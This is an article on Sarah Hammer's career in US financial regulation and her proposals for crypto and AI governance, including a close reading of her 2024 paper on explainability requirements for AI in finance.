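# Sarah Hammer: Her Career in Financial Regulation and Her Work on AI Governance

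## Education and posts in finance and government

Sarah Hammer is a US lawyer and financial executive who has worked as a trader, a Treasury official, a state banking regulator and a university administrator. She also writes about how governments should oversee artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Hammer, Sarah*, a biography on the website of SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, she now heads compliance for trading, digital assets and AI at the brokerage firm Charles Schwab. RegHorizon's *Sarah Hammer* also places her at Schwab, as a managing director, and describes her posts at the Wharton School and the University of Pennsylvania's law school in the past tense. Older biographies that list her at Wharton are out of date.

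Hammer's career is relevant to AI governance because finance already has officials with legal powers who regularly examine private firms, and many proposals for AI would have to create such a system. She bases her own ideas on the financial system's model, and has proposed a federal AI office with a nonvoting seat on the main council of US financial regulators. How much credibility her experience gives such proposals depends on what she did in office. Public records establish some of the dates and duties, but the only source for much of the rest is Hammer herself or a biography on the website of an organisation she has worked with.

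### How the United States divides financial oversight

The Treasury makes policy. Its staff study the financial system, advise the Treasury Secretary and recommend changes in the law. The only part of the Treasury that examines banks is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an independent bureau. It supervises institutions that hold more than $17 trillion in assets, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Banking Regulator Testifies On Digital Transition, Climate Risks* (2024).

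Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules and carry out financial supervision, the continuing examination of banks and other financial firms. For banks, the OCC shares this work with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Each state can also charter and supervise banks, so a state-chartered bank usually answers to both a state regulator and a federal one. States also license many lenders and other firms that are not banks, and they do most of the regulating of insurance. Hammer told an audience in Florida in May 2023 that the United States has "a more complicated regulatory framework than many other countries", according to Jax Daily Record's *University of Pennsylvania professor presents primer on blockchain*.

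A bank examiner's central test is safety and soundness, meaning whether managers run the bank in a way that makes it unlikely to fail. Examiners apply this test to one firm at a time, whereas systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads and damages the whole financial system. For example, a bank that has to sell bonds at a loss to repay its depositors can frighten depositors at other banks that hold similar bonds. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, to watch for such threats. The FSOC can designate a nonbank firm as systemically important, which subjects it to additional regulation.

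### Education and work in the private sector

Hammer holds a law degree (JD) from the University of Pennsylvania, an MBA from Wharton and a Master of Studies in international human rights law from Oxford. Her biographies don't give dates for the degrees. As an undergraduate she won a Harry S. Truman Scholarship. In the Oxford Law Faculty's interview *Sarah Hammer*, she recalled writing her Oxford dissertation on the legal rights of children and working on it with Geraldine Van Bueren, one of the drafters of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. She said the ideas that stayed with her for her later work included how domestic and international law relate, and which tasks belong to national bodies and which to supranational ones.

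Hammer's biographies list finance jobs at Tudor Investments, BlackRock, JP Morgan Chase, PIMCO and Vanguard. Her work covered general management, portfolio management, trading, marketing, research and analytics, but the biographies do not specify which work she did at each firm or give years.

On Citigroup's podcast *The Future of Finance* in 2022, Hammer said that she started as a derivatives trader and that her interest in financial technology came from trading credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a borrower fails to repay its debt. Her attention went to clearing and settlement, the stage after two traders agree on a price, when their records have to match and the money and the asset have to change hands. She said that this takes two days, sometimes longer, and that the delay creates risk in the financial system. Either side can fail during the wait and leave the other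 without the money or the asset it was owed. She came to see blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, as one possible way to shorten the delay.

Hammer gave the Oxford Law Faculty more detail about her work at Vanguard. Between 2013 and 2015, regulators and the industry argued over whether the FSOC should designate large asset managers as systemically important, and she led Vanguard's research on the question. The work involved analysing the risks in asset management and coordinating with other large firms and trade associations. Before she joined the department that chairs the FSOC, she had therefore dealt with it on behalf of a company it might have regulated.

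Her other project at Vanguard, with a member of its board, lasted two years. The team looked for the factors behind long-term growth in large companies and then applied its findings to case studies in asset management. By her account, the findings pointed to a key role for fintech (technology used to provide or change financial services) before the subject was fashionable.

### The Treasury

Hammer went from Vanguard to the Treasury, where she was director of the Office of Financial Institutions Policy and acting deputy assistant secretary for financial institutions. The public broadcaster WITF reported in *Josh Shapiro taps ex-lawmakers, university officials for Cabinet* (2023) that she had held senior positions under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, which means she arrived by January 2017.

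The deputy works under the assistant secretary for financial institutions. When the U.S. Senate considered Amias Gerety for the assistant secretary post during the 2015–16 Congress, senators heard that he would manage the Treasury's work on regulation and legislation affecting financial institutions, including the designation of systemically important firms. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary for Financial Institutions Graham Steele* describes a portfolio that included banks, credit unions, insurance and cybersecurity.

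Hammer told the Oxford faculty that she oversaw three offices at the same time, with more than 100 subject specialists and 28 people reporting directly to her. The offices advised and coordinated, while other agencies examined the firms. Besides the Office of Financial Institutions Policy, she oversaw the Federal Insurance Office, which does not regulate insurers. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Federal Advisory Committee on Insurance (FACI) Summary* (2017), the minutes of a meeting on 6 December of that year, describes it as an insurance expert for the rest of the federal government. It also administers the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. The third office, Critical Infrastructure Protection and Compliance Policy, handled cybersecurity. In this area the Treasury coordinated the financial sector and left others to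 set standards. It spread good practice, tried to improve the flow of information, and hosted exercises in which companies rehearsed their communications for an attack.

Hammer's time as acting deputy had probably ended by mid-2017. Jared Sawyer joined the Treasury as deputy assistant secretary for financial institutions policy on 12 June, according to ProPublica's database entry *Jared Cody Sawyer*. His title is nearly identical to hers, which suggests that he took over the post she had been filling. If so, she held another position for her remaining months at the Treasury. She told the Oxford faculty that she moved to academia at the end of the year. It is less clear when she became acting deputy. The U.S. Treasury Department's minutes of the 11 May insurance committee meeting do not list her as present, but this is weak evidence that she had not yet started, since an official who oversees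 an office need not attend its committee meetings.

The same committee discussed AI on 17 August, and Hammer was again not on the attendance list. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, Sharad Sachdev, a managing director at the consulting firm Accenture, told the members that bots can often reach the correct outcome without humans knowing how they reached it or which variables mattered. This is the problem of explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reached a decision or prediction. The Treasury's insurance advisers heard about it seven years before Hammer published on it.

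Her biographies also say she led a cross-functional team on a full review of the financial regulatory framework. The description fits the review that followed Trump's Executive Order 13772 of 3 February 2017. The order set out core principles for financial regulation, including consumer choice and the competitiveness of US firms abroad, and required the Treasury to identify laws and rules that helped or hindered them. The Treasury published its first report, *A Financial System That Creates Economic Opportunities*, on banks and credit unions, on 12 June, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Trump Administration Sets Forth Recommendations for Consumer Finance Regulatory Reform*. Reports on capital markets and on asset management and insurance followed in October, and the Treasury planned a fourth, on fintech and non-bank firms, for early 2018.

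The reports are therefore easy to date, but Hammer's share in them is harder to establish. The first appeared on the day Sawyer started, so much of the work on it must have preceded him, which is consistent with her account. But Sawyer explained the reports to the insurance committee in December, and the evidence that Hammer led the team comes from her interview and her biographies. The judgement that the work "undoubtedly had a major impact on the financial sector" is Hammer's own, from her remarks to the Oxford faculty.

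One of the Treasury's recommendations related to the question Hammer had worked on at Vanguard. Sawyer told the committee that the department wanted the FSOC to prioritise risky activities across a whole industry, and to analyse any single firm more rigorously before designating it. Both changes would make the FSOC less likely to designate an asset manager. It is unclear whether Hammer contributed to them.

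According to her biographies, Hammer also served on the board of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit that Congress created in 1970 to protect the customers of failed brokerage firms. SIPC asks a court to appoint a trustee, who returns the customers' cash and securities. If the firm's assets fall short, SIPC advances up to $500,000 per customer, with a limit of $250,000 on claims for cash. The Treasury Secretary appoints one of its seven directors from among the department's officers and employees. Hammer cannot have held that seat in 2016, because SIPC's *2016 Annual Report*, dated 28 April 2017, lists Mark Kaufman as the Treasury's director and shows that he attended all nine board meetings in 2016. She most likely served in the remaining months of 2017.

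The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) is the federal insurer that pays pensions when a private employer's plan fails. Hammer supported the Treasury Secretary, who sits on its board, but was not a board member herself. An older biography on Wharton Online says she "assisted" the Secretary with the board responsibilities, and a newer one from SIFMA describes her as "principal staff to the Treasury Secretary" for the corporation.

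### Pennsylvania's banking department in 2023

After five years back at Wharton, Hammer returned to government. On 12 January 2023, Pennsylvania's governor-elect, Josh Shapiro, chose her to lead the state's Department of Banking and Securities, which examines firms directly. She promised to strengthen consumer protection while seeing that the industry "operates fairly and efficiently", as quoted in PoliticsPA's *Shapiro Taps Siger, Carroll, Hammer and Browne For Cabinet Posts*. The appointment needed approval from the Republican-controlled state Senate, and she served as acting secretary until the Senate made its decision.

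According to her biographies, the Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities regulates and supervises about 290,000 bank and non-bank entities with $3.5 trillion in assets under management. The department's October 2023 release, *Wendy Spicher Unanimously Confirmed As Secretary of the Pennsylvania Department of Banking*, gives a similar count: more than 160 state-chartered banks, credit unions and trust companies, more than 30,000 non-bank licensees, and more than 275,000 investment firms and professionals who do business with Pennsylvanians. About nine in ten of the entities are thus investment firms or individual professionals. They probably also account for most of the $3.5 trillion, since assets under management measures the money that firms invest for clients.

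In March 2023, about two months after Hammer took up the post, Silicon Valley Bank in California and Signature Bank in New York failed within days of each other. Neither held a Pennsylvania charter. By 20 March, the Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities had responded with a short statement in her name, *Pennsylvania Acting Secretary of Banking and Securities Sarah Hammer Releases Statement*. She said that the department examines the state's banks for "capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity", the six headings under which US examiners commonly rate a bank. Capital absorbs losses, liquidity is the ability to pay depositors when they ask for their money, and sensitivity is the harm that a change in interest rates or other market prices would do. She added that the department was working with federal regulators and monitoring the situation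 closely, but she announced no new measures.

Over the rest of that spring, the Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities issued releases on matters such as its securities examination priorities, consumer events and a student competition. The bank failures do not appear in any of the titles.

At the Florida talk on 31 May, Hammer said that the failed banks had very different business models but shared "the liquidity issue". She said depositors had rushed to withdraw their money, partly because of social media posts that questioned the banks' health. She thought cryptocurrency may have played a role in some of the failures but was not a central cause.

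In the biographies from SIFMA and RegHorizon, and in Business Law Today's *Sarah Hammer*, she "successfully led the agency through the 2023 banking crisis". In American Law Institute's *Sarah Hammer* and Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Sarah Hammer*, she "led" the department through it. Outside evidence supports only the plainer version. State releases confirm that she headed the department and spoke for it during the failures, but they do not cover how its banks fared or what she decided. Because bank examiners keep their findings confidential, the department may have acted out of public view, and an outsider cannot tell whether she led it skilfully or the crisis mostly happened elsewhere. "Successfully" is therefore the biographies' own judgement. Descriptions of her role at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, have also become grander over time. Wharton Online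 lists her on the union's Independent Management Advisory Committee, while the newer biographies put her on the agency's board.

City & State reported in *A stocked cabinet* (2023) that Hammer left the administration in May 2023, after about four months and without a confirmation vote, but gave no reason. At the talk on 31 May she already appeared under her Wharton titles. Wendy Spicher, a career specialist in bank supervision and former deputy secretary for depository institutions at the department, served as interim acting secretary, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Nominates Secretary of Banking and Securities*. Shapiro nominated Spicher on 7 July, and the Senate confirmed her 50 to 0 on 25 October.

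## Wharton, Penn Carey Law and the move from digital assets to AI

Hammer went to Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, after leaving the Treasury at the end of 2017. Four months in Pennsylvania's government interrupted her career there. At Wharton she wrote first about digital assets and then about AI, and the programme she ran for start-ups made the same switch.

### Posts at Wharton

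Her first job at Wharton was in alternative investments, meaning assets other than ordinary shares, bonds and cash. Her biography on the course website Coursera, which appears to be her oldest, lists her as senior director of the school's programme on the subject, which covered private equity, hedge funds, venture capital and wealth management. She later also became managing director of the Stevens Center for Innovation in Finance, and her work expanded to include fintech. By then she also led a diversity initiative, according to a biography from the Americas Society/Council of the Americas, a business forum.

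Wharton described her time in state government as a leave of absence. By July 2023 she was back as executive director, and newer biographies list her alternative investments and Stevens Center posts as former positions. According to Business Law Today, she also chaired Wharton Future of Finance.

As an executive director at Wharton, Hammer held a staff post with responsibility for particular projects. A dean heads the school, whereas at many charities the executive director is in charge. The Point Zero Forum, a financial technology conference, gives her title more clearly as "Executive Director of Financial Technology Initiatives". Other organisations are less precise. *Member Spotlight* (2024), a notice from the Bretton Woods Committee, which promotes international economic cooperation, calls her "Executive Director of The Wharton School".

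Hammer still used her Wharton titles when she testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2025, so she moved to Charles Schwab after that. Her Point Zero Forum biography for a June 2026 session lists her at Wharton, but it also gives her a UN role that ended in 2023, so it is poor evidence of where she worked that summer.

### The Cypher Accelerator

An accelerator gives young companies a short training course and introduces them to investors, often in return for a share of each company. Hammer's accelerator, the Wharton Cypher Accelerator, takes no share, according to Wharton's *Fueling FinTech's Next Generation*. Student managers run it day to day. In spring 2023, while Hammer was on leave and her colleague David Erickson was in charge, six companies attended about fifty online workshops over seven weeks. Founders learned how to develop a product, set up a legal structure and deal with investors,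 then presented their companies at a demo day in New York.

Cypher started in 2021 as a blockchain programme. Hammer told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2021), the university's student newspaper, that the programme would cover uses in health care, insurance and agriculture as well as cryptocurrencies. When the first group of companies joined, she told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2022) that one goal was "to help support the crypto and blockchain ecosystem".

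That ecosystem shrank in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices collapsed and FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt in November. Cypher opened to AI companies in autumn 2023, and the Wharton Club of Philadelphia's *Wharton Cypher Accelerator Demo and Innovation Day* (2024) called the next demo day a relaunch. The following year, Wharton (2025) listed five new companies, which worked on travel rewards, online debates, biomedical data, vetting content creators and reading fans' emotions. Most of them used AI or statistical models, and Wharton's descriptions of the five do not mention blockchain.

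Through Cypher, Hammer worked with companies in an industry whose rules she was writing about. Cypher's senior advisers came from investment firms including Andreessen Horowitz, a major backer of crypto companies. According to the programme from Wharton (2025), the speakers on digital assets at the April 2025 demo day were the chief legal officers of Coinbase and Lightspark and the president of Circle, which issues a dollar-linked token. All three companies had a direct interest in US crypto law.

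In her 2025 Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Sarah Hammer*, Hammer disclosed that she often worked directly with start-ups as head of an accelerator, and said that uncertain rules had left well-intentioned companies without a way to comply. Cypher takes no equity, so it has no shares that would gain from a friendlier law, and some of her proposals would restrict the industry. But her evidence about what start-ups need comes partly from running a programme that exists to help them.

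### Teaching at the law school

Hammer was an adjunct professor at the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School. Adjuncts teach part-time, usually one or two courses alongside another job, and do not have tenure. Wharton calls her "Professor Sarah Hammer" because of this post.

Her course was for upper-level students studying for the JD, the standard US law degree. Her Coursera biography describes it as a course on the transformation of the financial sector, while later biographies describe it as a course on financial regulation. She also taught capital markets to executives at Wharton. Coursera and Wharton Online both have instructor profiles of her. The Florence School of Banking and Finance lists a 2022 "TIME Best Crypto Course" award for her but doesn't name the course.

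She later became academic director of the law school's programmes on AI and digital assets, according to RegHorizon. These were executive education programmes, which are short, non-degree courses for working professionals.

Hammer was also an affiliated scholar at the Penn Program on Regulation, which publishes The Regulatory Review. The Review published two of the most useful accounts of her ideas, a summary of her main article on crypto and an interview about AI. Both are clear, and accurate as far as they can be checked against her own papers, but they come from inside her university and neither includes a critic's view.

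### From blockchain to "crypto standards"

Hammer's first paper on blockchain was *The Blockchain Ecosystem*, a 39-page working paper whose first version she completed in November 2018. She later called it "one of the original papers on the blockchain ecosystem", but "original" overstates how early it was, since Bitcoin was nearly ten years old by then. The paper continued her interest in settlement risk from her trading days. She cited it in her 2025 testimony to support the claim that blockchain could reduce that risk and speed up cross-border payments.

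With Drew Weissman, who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine, Hammer also led the launch of the university's first digital asset, a 3D work commemorating the invention of the mRNA technology behind the main COVID-19 vaccines. It appears to have been a non-fungible token, a blockchain entry that records who owns a particular item. The asset was a collectible and had little to do with settlement, and the project is better evidence of her role at the university than of her views on regulation.

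Hammer's main work on digital assets is *A Comprehensive Approach to Crypto Regulation*, a 2023 article in the University of Pennsylvania Journal of Business Law. She wrote it with Brett Hemenway Falk, who directs the university's Crypto and Society Lab. A 2022 working paper in her name, *Taming the Wild West*, was probably an earlier version.

The article is about a market where programmers write many of the rules. A smart contract is a blockchain program that carries out transactions automatically. *Decoding Cryptocurrency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that Hemenway Falk and Hammer warned that any developer can write one that refuses some users or alters other people's transactions at random. They proposed a three-part framework in response.

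The first part is "crypto standards", common technical rules for writing this software. They compared these with HTTP, the protocol that lets web browsers and servers from different makers exchange pages. Shared code would also save new developers from writing their own. Their other model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, backed by federal law, that tests and licenses US stockbrokers. A similar body could license people who develop digital assets.

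These two models work differently. HTTP spread without enforcement because software that ignores it cannot communicate with the rest of the web. A smart contract, however, can follow every technical standard and still be written to cheat its users. FINRA can deal with dishonest brokers because those it expels lose the right to do business. Hemenway Falk and Hammer accepted that standards would not be enough and made strong national consumer protection the second part of the framework.

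They drew the protections from a review of the major bills then before legislators. There are five:

- Issuers must act honestly, fairly and professionally, and must prevent, manage and disclose conflicts of interest.
- They must disclose customers' rights and risks, the reserves behind an asset, fees, how to redeem it and how to settle disputes. They must also say whether they lend out or pledge customers' assets.
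- They must explain how they govern the asset, including who can freeze an account, reverse a payment or blacklist a user.
- They must state what happens to customers' assets if the issuer becomes insolvent.
- They must explain the technology and give timely notice of important changes to the source code.

Most of this is familiar from ordinary financial law. The failure of FTX showed why the insolvency rule mattered. It affected 2.2 million users, according to Hammer's testimony, compared with 110,000 customer accounts in the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The rule on source code is newer, and exists because a developer can change the terms of a smart contract by changing the program.

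The third part is international standards. Digital assets cross borders easily, and a company can move to whichever country has the weakest rules. Hemenway Falk and Hammer admitted that international standards are hard to enforce, but thought that governments would be more likely to adopt a standard they had helped write.

They also described obstacles in the US. The law did not settle whether a cryptocurrency was a security or a commodity, or therefore which of two federal agencies should regulate it. Transactions were public, but the people behind them were anonymous. The framework did not remove either problem, and it depended on Congress to decide which agency was in charge.

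Hammer presented a more specific version of the framework to the Senate in 2025. She asked Congress to define the types of digital asset in law and name a primary regulator for each type of business. She wanted companies that issue stablecoins (tokens that aim to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar) to be licensed and to hold reserves covering every token in full. She also proposed banning algorithmic stablecoins, which have no reserves and rely on a program that adjusts supply against another cryptocurrency. One of these, TerraUSD, collapsed in May 2022, wiping out billions of dollars.

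Another of Hammer's proposals was close to her earlier work in derivatives. When a US company files for bankruptcy, an "automatic stay" stops creditors from seizing its assets, so that none can collect before the rest. Derivatives contracts are exempt, because a freeze could leave the other parties short of cash and cause more failures. Hammer wanted the same exemption for stablecoins that firms use to settle trades, but not for those they hold as savings. She acknowledged in a footnote that a stablecoin payment may be more like cash than a derivative. A drawback of the exemption is that creditors who aren't bound by the stay can take money that the others would have shared.

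She argued more broadly that clear rules attract business. "Businesses operate best when there's clarity", she said on a 2024 podcast, *Harnessing Technology*, made by TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis. She told the Senate that North America's share of stablecoin transfers traceable to a region fell from 82% in May 2022 to 61% in December 2024, while Europe's rose from 7% to about 21%. The European Union adopted a single crypto law, MiCA, during that period.

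The figures show that European use grew after the law passed, but they are weaker evidence that the law caused the growth. Hammer noted that FTX may have inflated the North American peak. In the data behind her other charts, only about 5% of active accounts and 20% of transactions could be assigned to a region. She also reported that the US rose from eighth to fourth in a ranking of retail adoption between 2021 and 2023, under the unclear rules she was criticising.

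### The same three parts for AI

In July 2023, within weeks of her return from state government, Hammer spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. In a January 2024 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Decoding Crypto Currency and AI Regulation*, she recalled telling the summit that AI held great promise and posed "unprecedented challenges", and that financial institutions had to secure their systems, protect sensitive data, train their models properly and treat customers fairly. She proposed governing AI in finance through national laws, international coordination and industry standards.

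This was the framework from the crypto article in a different order, as Hemenway Falk and Hammer had started from technical standards. In the 2024 interview, Hammer put national regulation first for digital assets too, and said industry standards would be stronger with a legal mandate behind them.

Only part of the framework transfers to AI. A smart contract's code sets its rules, so a competent programmer can read a change and work out what it will do. A generative AI model, which produces new text or images from patterns learned in training, depends mostly on billions of numbers set during that training, so a customer would learn very little from notice of a change in its source code. Hammer's summary of her Geneva remarks also has no equivalent of the five consumer protections. At this stage she had divided the work between governments, international bodies and industry but had yet to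 say what each should require.

The summit is an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) event. The interview and Hammer's newer biographies place her on the ITU's board, but the agency's records list her only on the Independent Management Advisory Committee, a panel of five outside experts. According to ITU's *Independent Management Advisory Committee (IMAC)*, the panel advises the agency's Council and Secretary-General on matters such as financial reporting, risk management and internal controls. The panel's work resembles that of a company's audit committee, and her seat on it gave her no authority over AI policy. Her work for AI for Good, where the interviewer said she led on AI in finance, was separate.

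She was already on the committee in 2019, when a selection panel recommended that the ITU reappoint her. The ITU Council then gave her a four-year term from 1 January 2020. Members normally serve four-year terms, but the Florence School's biography lists two terms over five years, so her first probably lasted about one year. She kept the seat while she ran Pennsylvania's banking department, and attended a meeting that ended on 1 November 2023, according to ITU's *Summary Report of the 37th IMAC meeting* (2023). The ITU had already said she could not serve again. By the next meeting, in March 2024, new members had joined and she had left. Her term had therefore almost certainly ended by the time the interview appeared.

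The interviewer also asked whether regulating AI so early had a downside. Hammer said that strong regulation was "immediately necessary" in some areas, such as protecting people from crime, but that elsewhere "a more principles-based approach may be appropriate". In that approach, the law sets an aim, such as treating customers fairly, and each firm decides how to meet it. Firms can adapt as the technology changes, but it is harder for them to know in advance whether they comply. Hammer had argued for crypto law because it would provide that kind of certainty. Apart from crime, she did not say which areas of AI need strong regulation.

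Her research was also moving toward AI. At Cypher's demo day in April 2024, she introduced a project on using machine learning to assess the liquidity risk of regional banks, according to Wharton's *Cypher Accelerator Demo and Innovation Day*. A year earlier, she had named liquidity as the common weakness of the banks that failed while she was in office. SIFMA is probably referring to this project when it says that she "led development of AI models to evaluate banking liquidity and lending risk".

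She also wrote for general readers. In November 2024 she published *Time for Offense*, a blog post calling for bold crypto legislation. Wharton's summary gives two-day settlement as an example of an outdated system, although most US share trades had moved to one-day settlement that May. Her series on AI, *From Algorithms to Innovation*, covered its uses and difficulties in global finance. One instalment, *From Algorithms to Alpha* ("alpha" means a return above the market's), discussed the balance between technology and human expertise in investing.

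## The 2024 paper on explaining AI decisions in finance

By October 2024, Hammer was more specific about what AI rules for finance should require. In *Navigating the Neural Network*, Hammer (2024) argued that regulators should start by making financial firms explain how their models reach decisions, and should ask for more explanation where a model can do more harm. The paper also proposes a senior AI function, an office to harmonise US rules. She wrote the paper as a chapter for an Oxford handbook on generative AI, and a third of its 21 pages is an appendix of existing laws.

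The paper cites Hammer's unpublished working paper *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, dated 4 December 2023, so she was writing on the subject within five months of her Geneva speech. She cites it where she warns that so many regulators may leave gaps between their rules or contradict each other, so she probably had that concern in 2023 too.

### Three uses of AI and the harm each can do

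Hammer supports her argument with examples from financial advice, trading and bank management. Traditionally, a human adviser met the client, asked about goals and risk tolerance, and drew up a plan using simple models. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots, can now do much of this if the firm adds a model with specialist financial knowledge. But the training data may reflect past discrimination. If women or racial minorities used to get worse investment recommendations or loan terms, the AI may continue to offer them worse ones.

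Firms have used machine learning in trading for decades. Hammer cites a 2021 survey in which 48% of hedge funds used AI to develop trading decisions. She worries that AI could disrupt markets, including through collusion between algorithms, a risk that Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied in a paper she cites. Human traders normally have to agree to collude, but programs that learn by trial and error may not need to, because each can learn that aggressive trading triggers a response from the others and that holding back is more profitable. If they all learn this, they earn more than they would by competing, at other investors' expense, and leave no message or contract for an investigator to find.

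The bank example is closest to Hammer's work as a regulator. After the 2008 crisis, US law and the international Basel III standards set complicated capital and liquidity requirements for banks. Some banks now use AI to forecast how much cash they will need, simulate crises and decide where to put their capital. A flaw in such a model can leave a bank short of cash, and an examiner who can't follow the model may not notice. If many banks' models share the flaw, it becomes a systemic risk.

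Hammer concludes that opaque models are the common problem. This fits advice and banking well, because the fault lies inside one firm's model, but it fits collusion less well, because collusion arises between models. A regulator could have a full explanation of every trading program in a market and find that each one was sensibly avoiding losses. To detect collusion, the regulator would have to study how the programs respond to one another.

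She writes that many of the concerns relate specifically to generative AI, which she dates from 2022, but her evidence is also older than that. The hedge fund survey is from 2021, and her figure that 60% of banks used AI and machine learning in risk management is from 2020. Both mostly describe older kinds of machine learning.

### Why she starts with explanations

As the alternative, Hammer considered benchmarking, in which a regulator judges a model by its results. Investors already judge equity funds this way, by comparing their returns with that of a published index. For AI, policymakers would first have to agree on what a good result is. In lending, for example, they might have to choose between equal approval rates for different groups and equal default rates among the people approved, since a model often cannot deliver both. Hammer also thought models were changing too fast for a firm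 standard.

Regulators can demand an explanation before they settle such arguments, which is a good reason to start with explanations. But the arguments still have to be settled later. An explanation may show that a lending model gives weight to an applicant's postcode, and somebody then has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### One loan model, explained three ways

Hammer distinguishes three levels of explanation. A local explanation accounts for a single decision. A cohort explanation tests the model on subsets of data not used in training, to find out whether it is biased or less accurate for some people. A global explanation identifies the inputs that most influence the model's decisions overall.

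The paper has no worked example, so the figures in this one are invented. A lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60.

One applicant scores 58, when the average for all applicants is 65. The local explanation is that heavy debt payments lower this person's score by 9 points relative to the average and a short time in the current job lowers it by another 3, while a good payment record raises it by 5. Sensitivity analysis, one of the techniques Hammer lists, goes further by changing an input and running the model again. If the applicant's debt payments fell from 45% of income to 38%, the score would rise to 61 and the lender would approve the loan.

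US law already requires a basic local explanation. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B on equal credit opportunity, a lender must give the applicant specific reasons, not just say that 58 was below the pass mark. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Here the letter would name debt and time in the job. It would not have to explain how either factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result.

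Suppose the same lender approves 49% of applicants from one group and 70% from another. The gap does not prove bias, because the groups may differ in their debts or payment records. For a cohort explanation, testers run the model without the input for time in the job, and the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 6. They also look at past borrowers who scored between 60 and 65. Of these, 3% in the first group defaulted, compared with 6% in the second. The model is giving the first group scores that are too low, and time in the job is the likely reason.

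To get a global explanation, the testers shuffle the values of one input at a time among all applicants and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Debt accounts for 45% of the loss, payment record for 35%, time in the job for 12% and savings for 8%. An examiner who saw only this ranking might pay little attention to time in the job, even though it produces most of the gap between the groups. A regulator who asks for an explanation therefore has to specify which kind.

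### Her three risk levels

Hammer proposes to sort uses of AI by risk, so that regulators can demand more explanation where more is at stake. In summary, her table reads:

| Risk | What puts a use at this level | Her examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | It could discriminate, move financial markets or cost clients large sums, or it detects fraud and money laundering | Financial advice, insurance underwriting for individuals, home loan decisions, hiring |
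| Medium | It handles sensitive customer data, is open to privacy breaches or could manipulate customers | Customer service chatbots, analysis of internal documents |
| Low | It automates routine work or analyses documents that are not sensitive | Marketing materials, calendars, data entry, meeting notes |

A regulator could not yet write a rule from the table, because it ranks uses without specifying which kind of explanation each level requires. A home loan model is high-risk, for example, but Hammer does not say whether the applicant should get a local explanation, the examiner a global one, or both. Elsewhere she quotes Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, who said in 2021 that there need not be a "one-size-fits-all approach" to explaining machine learning. Hammer agrees that the right explanation depends on who needs it and what the model is for. A second table would have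 applied that principle by matching explanations to audiences.

The high-risk examples also omit trading models and bank liquidity models, two of the three cases on which she builds the paper. Her criteria would cover both, since a trading model can move markets and she counts "mission-critical operations" at a financial institution as high-risk.

The table lists marketing materials as low-risk, but Hammer concedes in the text that biased marketing could harm disadvantaged people, who might never hear about products that would help them. Marketing can also manipulate customers, and manipulation is one of her criteria for medium risk.

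Sorting by product is difficult because one product can fall into two risk levels. A chatbot that answers questions about account balances handles sensitive data and belongs at medium risk. If a customer asks in the same conversation where to invest $20,000 and the chatbot recommends a fund, it is giving financial advice, which is high-risk. The safest way to apply the table is to classify a chatbot by the riskiest thing it can do. To keep the medium rating, a bank would have to block investment advice and pass those questions to a person or to a separate system that meets the stricter requirements.

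Hammer offers the table only as "a starting point for discussion and refinement", and mentions that regulators could classify models by their technical design instead. She also acknowledges drawbacks to explainability. It costs money, which firms may recover from customers. Firms may replace a complex model with a simpler one that is easier to explain but performs worse. A detailed explanation can expose trade secrets or help people manipulate the system, as when an investor alters a profile to be accepted by a trading platform.

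Lost performance is the most serious of these objections, because a less accurate lending model turns away people who would have repaid. The objections about secrecy and gaming depend on who receives the explanation. Neither is a strong reason to withhold it from bank examiners, whose findings are confidential. Applicants are more likely to act on what they learn, but some of what looks like gaming helps the lender. If the applicant in the loan example pays off debt to gain 3 points, the lender gets a safer borrower.

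### The legal appendix two years later

The appendix covers 14 legal frameworks, by Hammer's count, from the Basel bank standards and European data protection law to US rules for lenders, brokers and investment advisers. Some are directly relevant to her examples. The EU's MiFID II directive, for instance, lets regulators require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies.

The number of laws that clearly require an explanation is well below 14. She also counted laws with a "propensity" to require one, a very broad category that includes a rule on the resilience of trading systems that, as she notes, has no explainability requirement. Her entries for the US derivatives regulator are a request for comments and an advisory report, neither of which is binding. She also writes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act "arguably" entitles consumers to an explanation of the model behind a decision,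 because it lets them see all the information in their credit file. But a credit bureau holds that file, while the model usually belongs to a lender.

Several of the US entries in the paper are no longer in effect. President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The order had encouraged independent regulators to consider clarifying what firms must be able to explain about their AI, so revoking it removed political pressure on banks but none of their legal duties.

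In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. The proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to check whether their technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC ruled out a final version and said any future action would take a new proposal. Hammer had pointed out that the rule was not yet in force.

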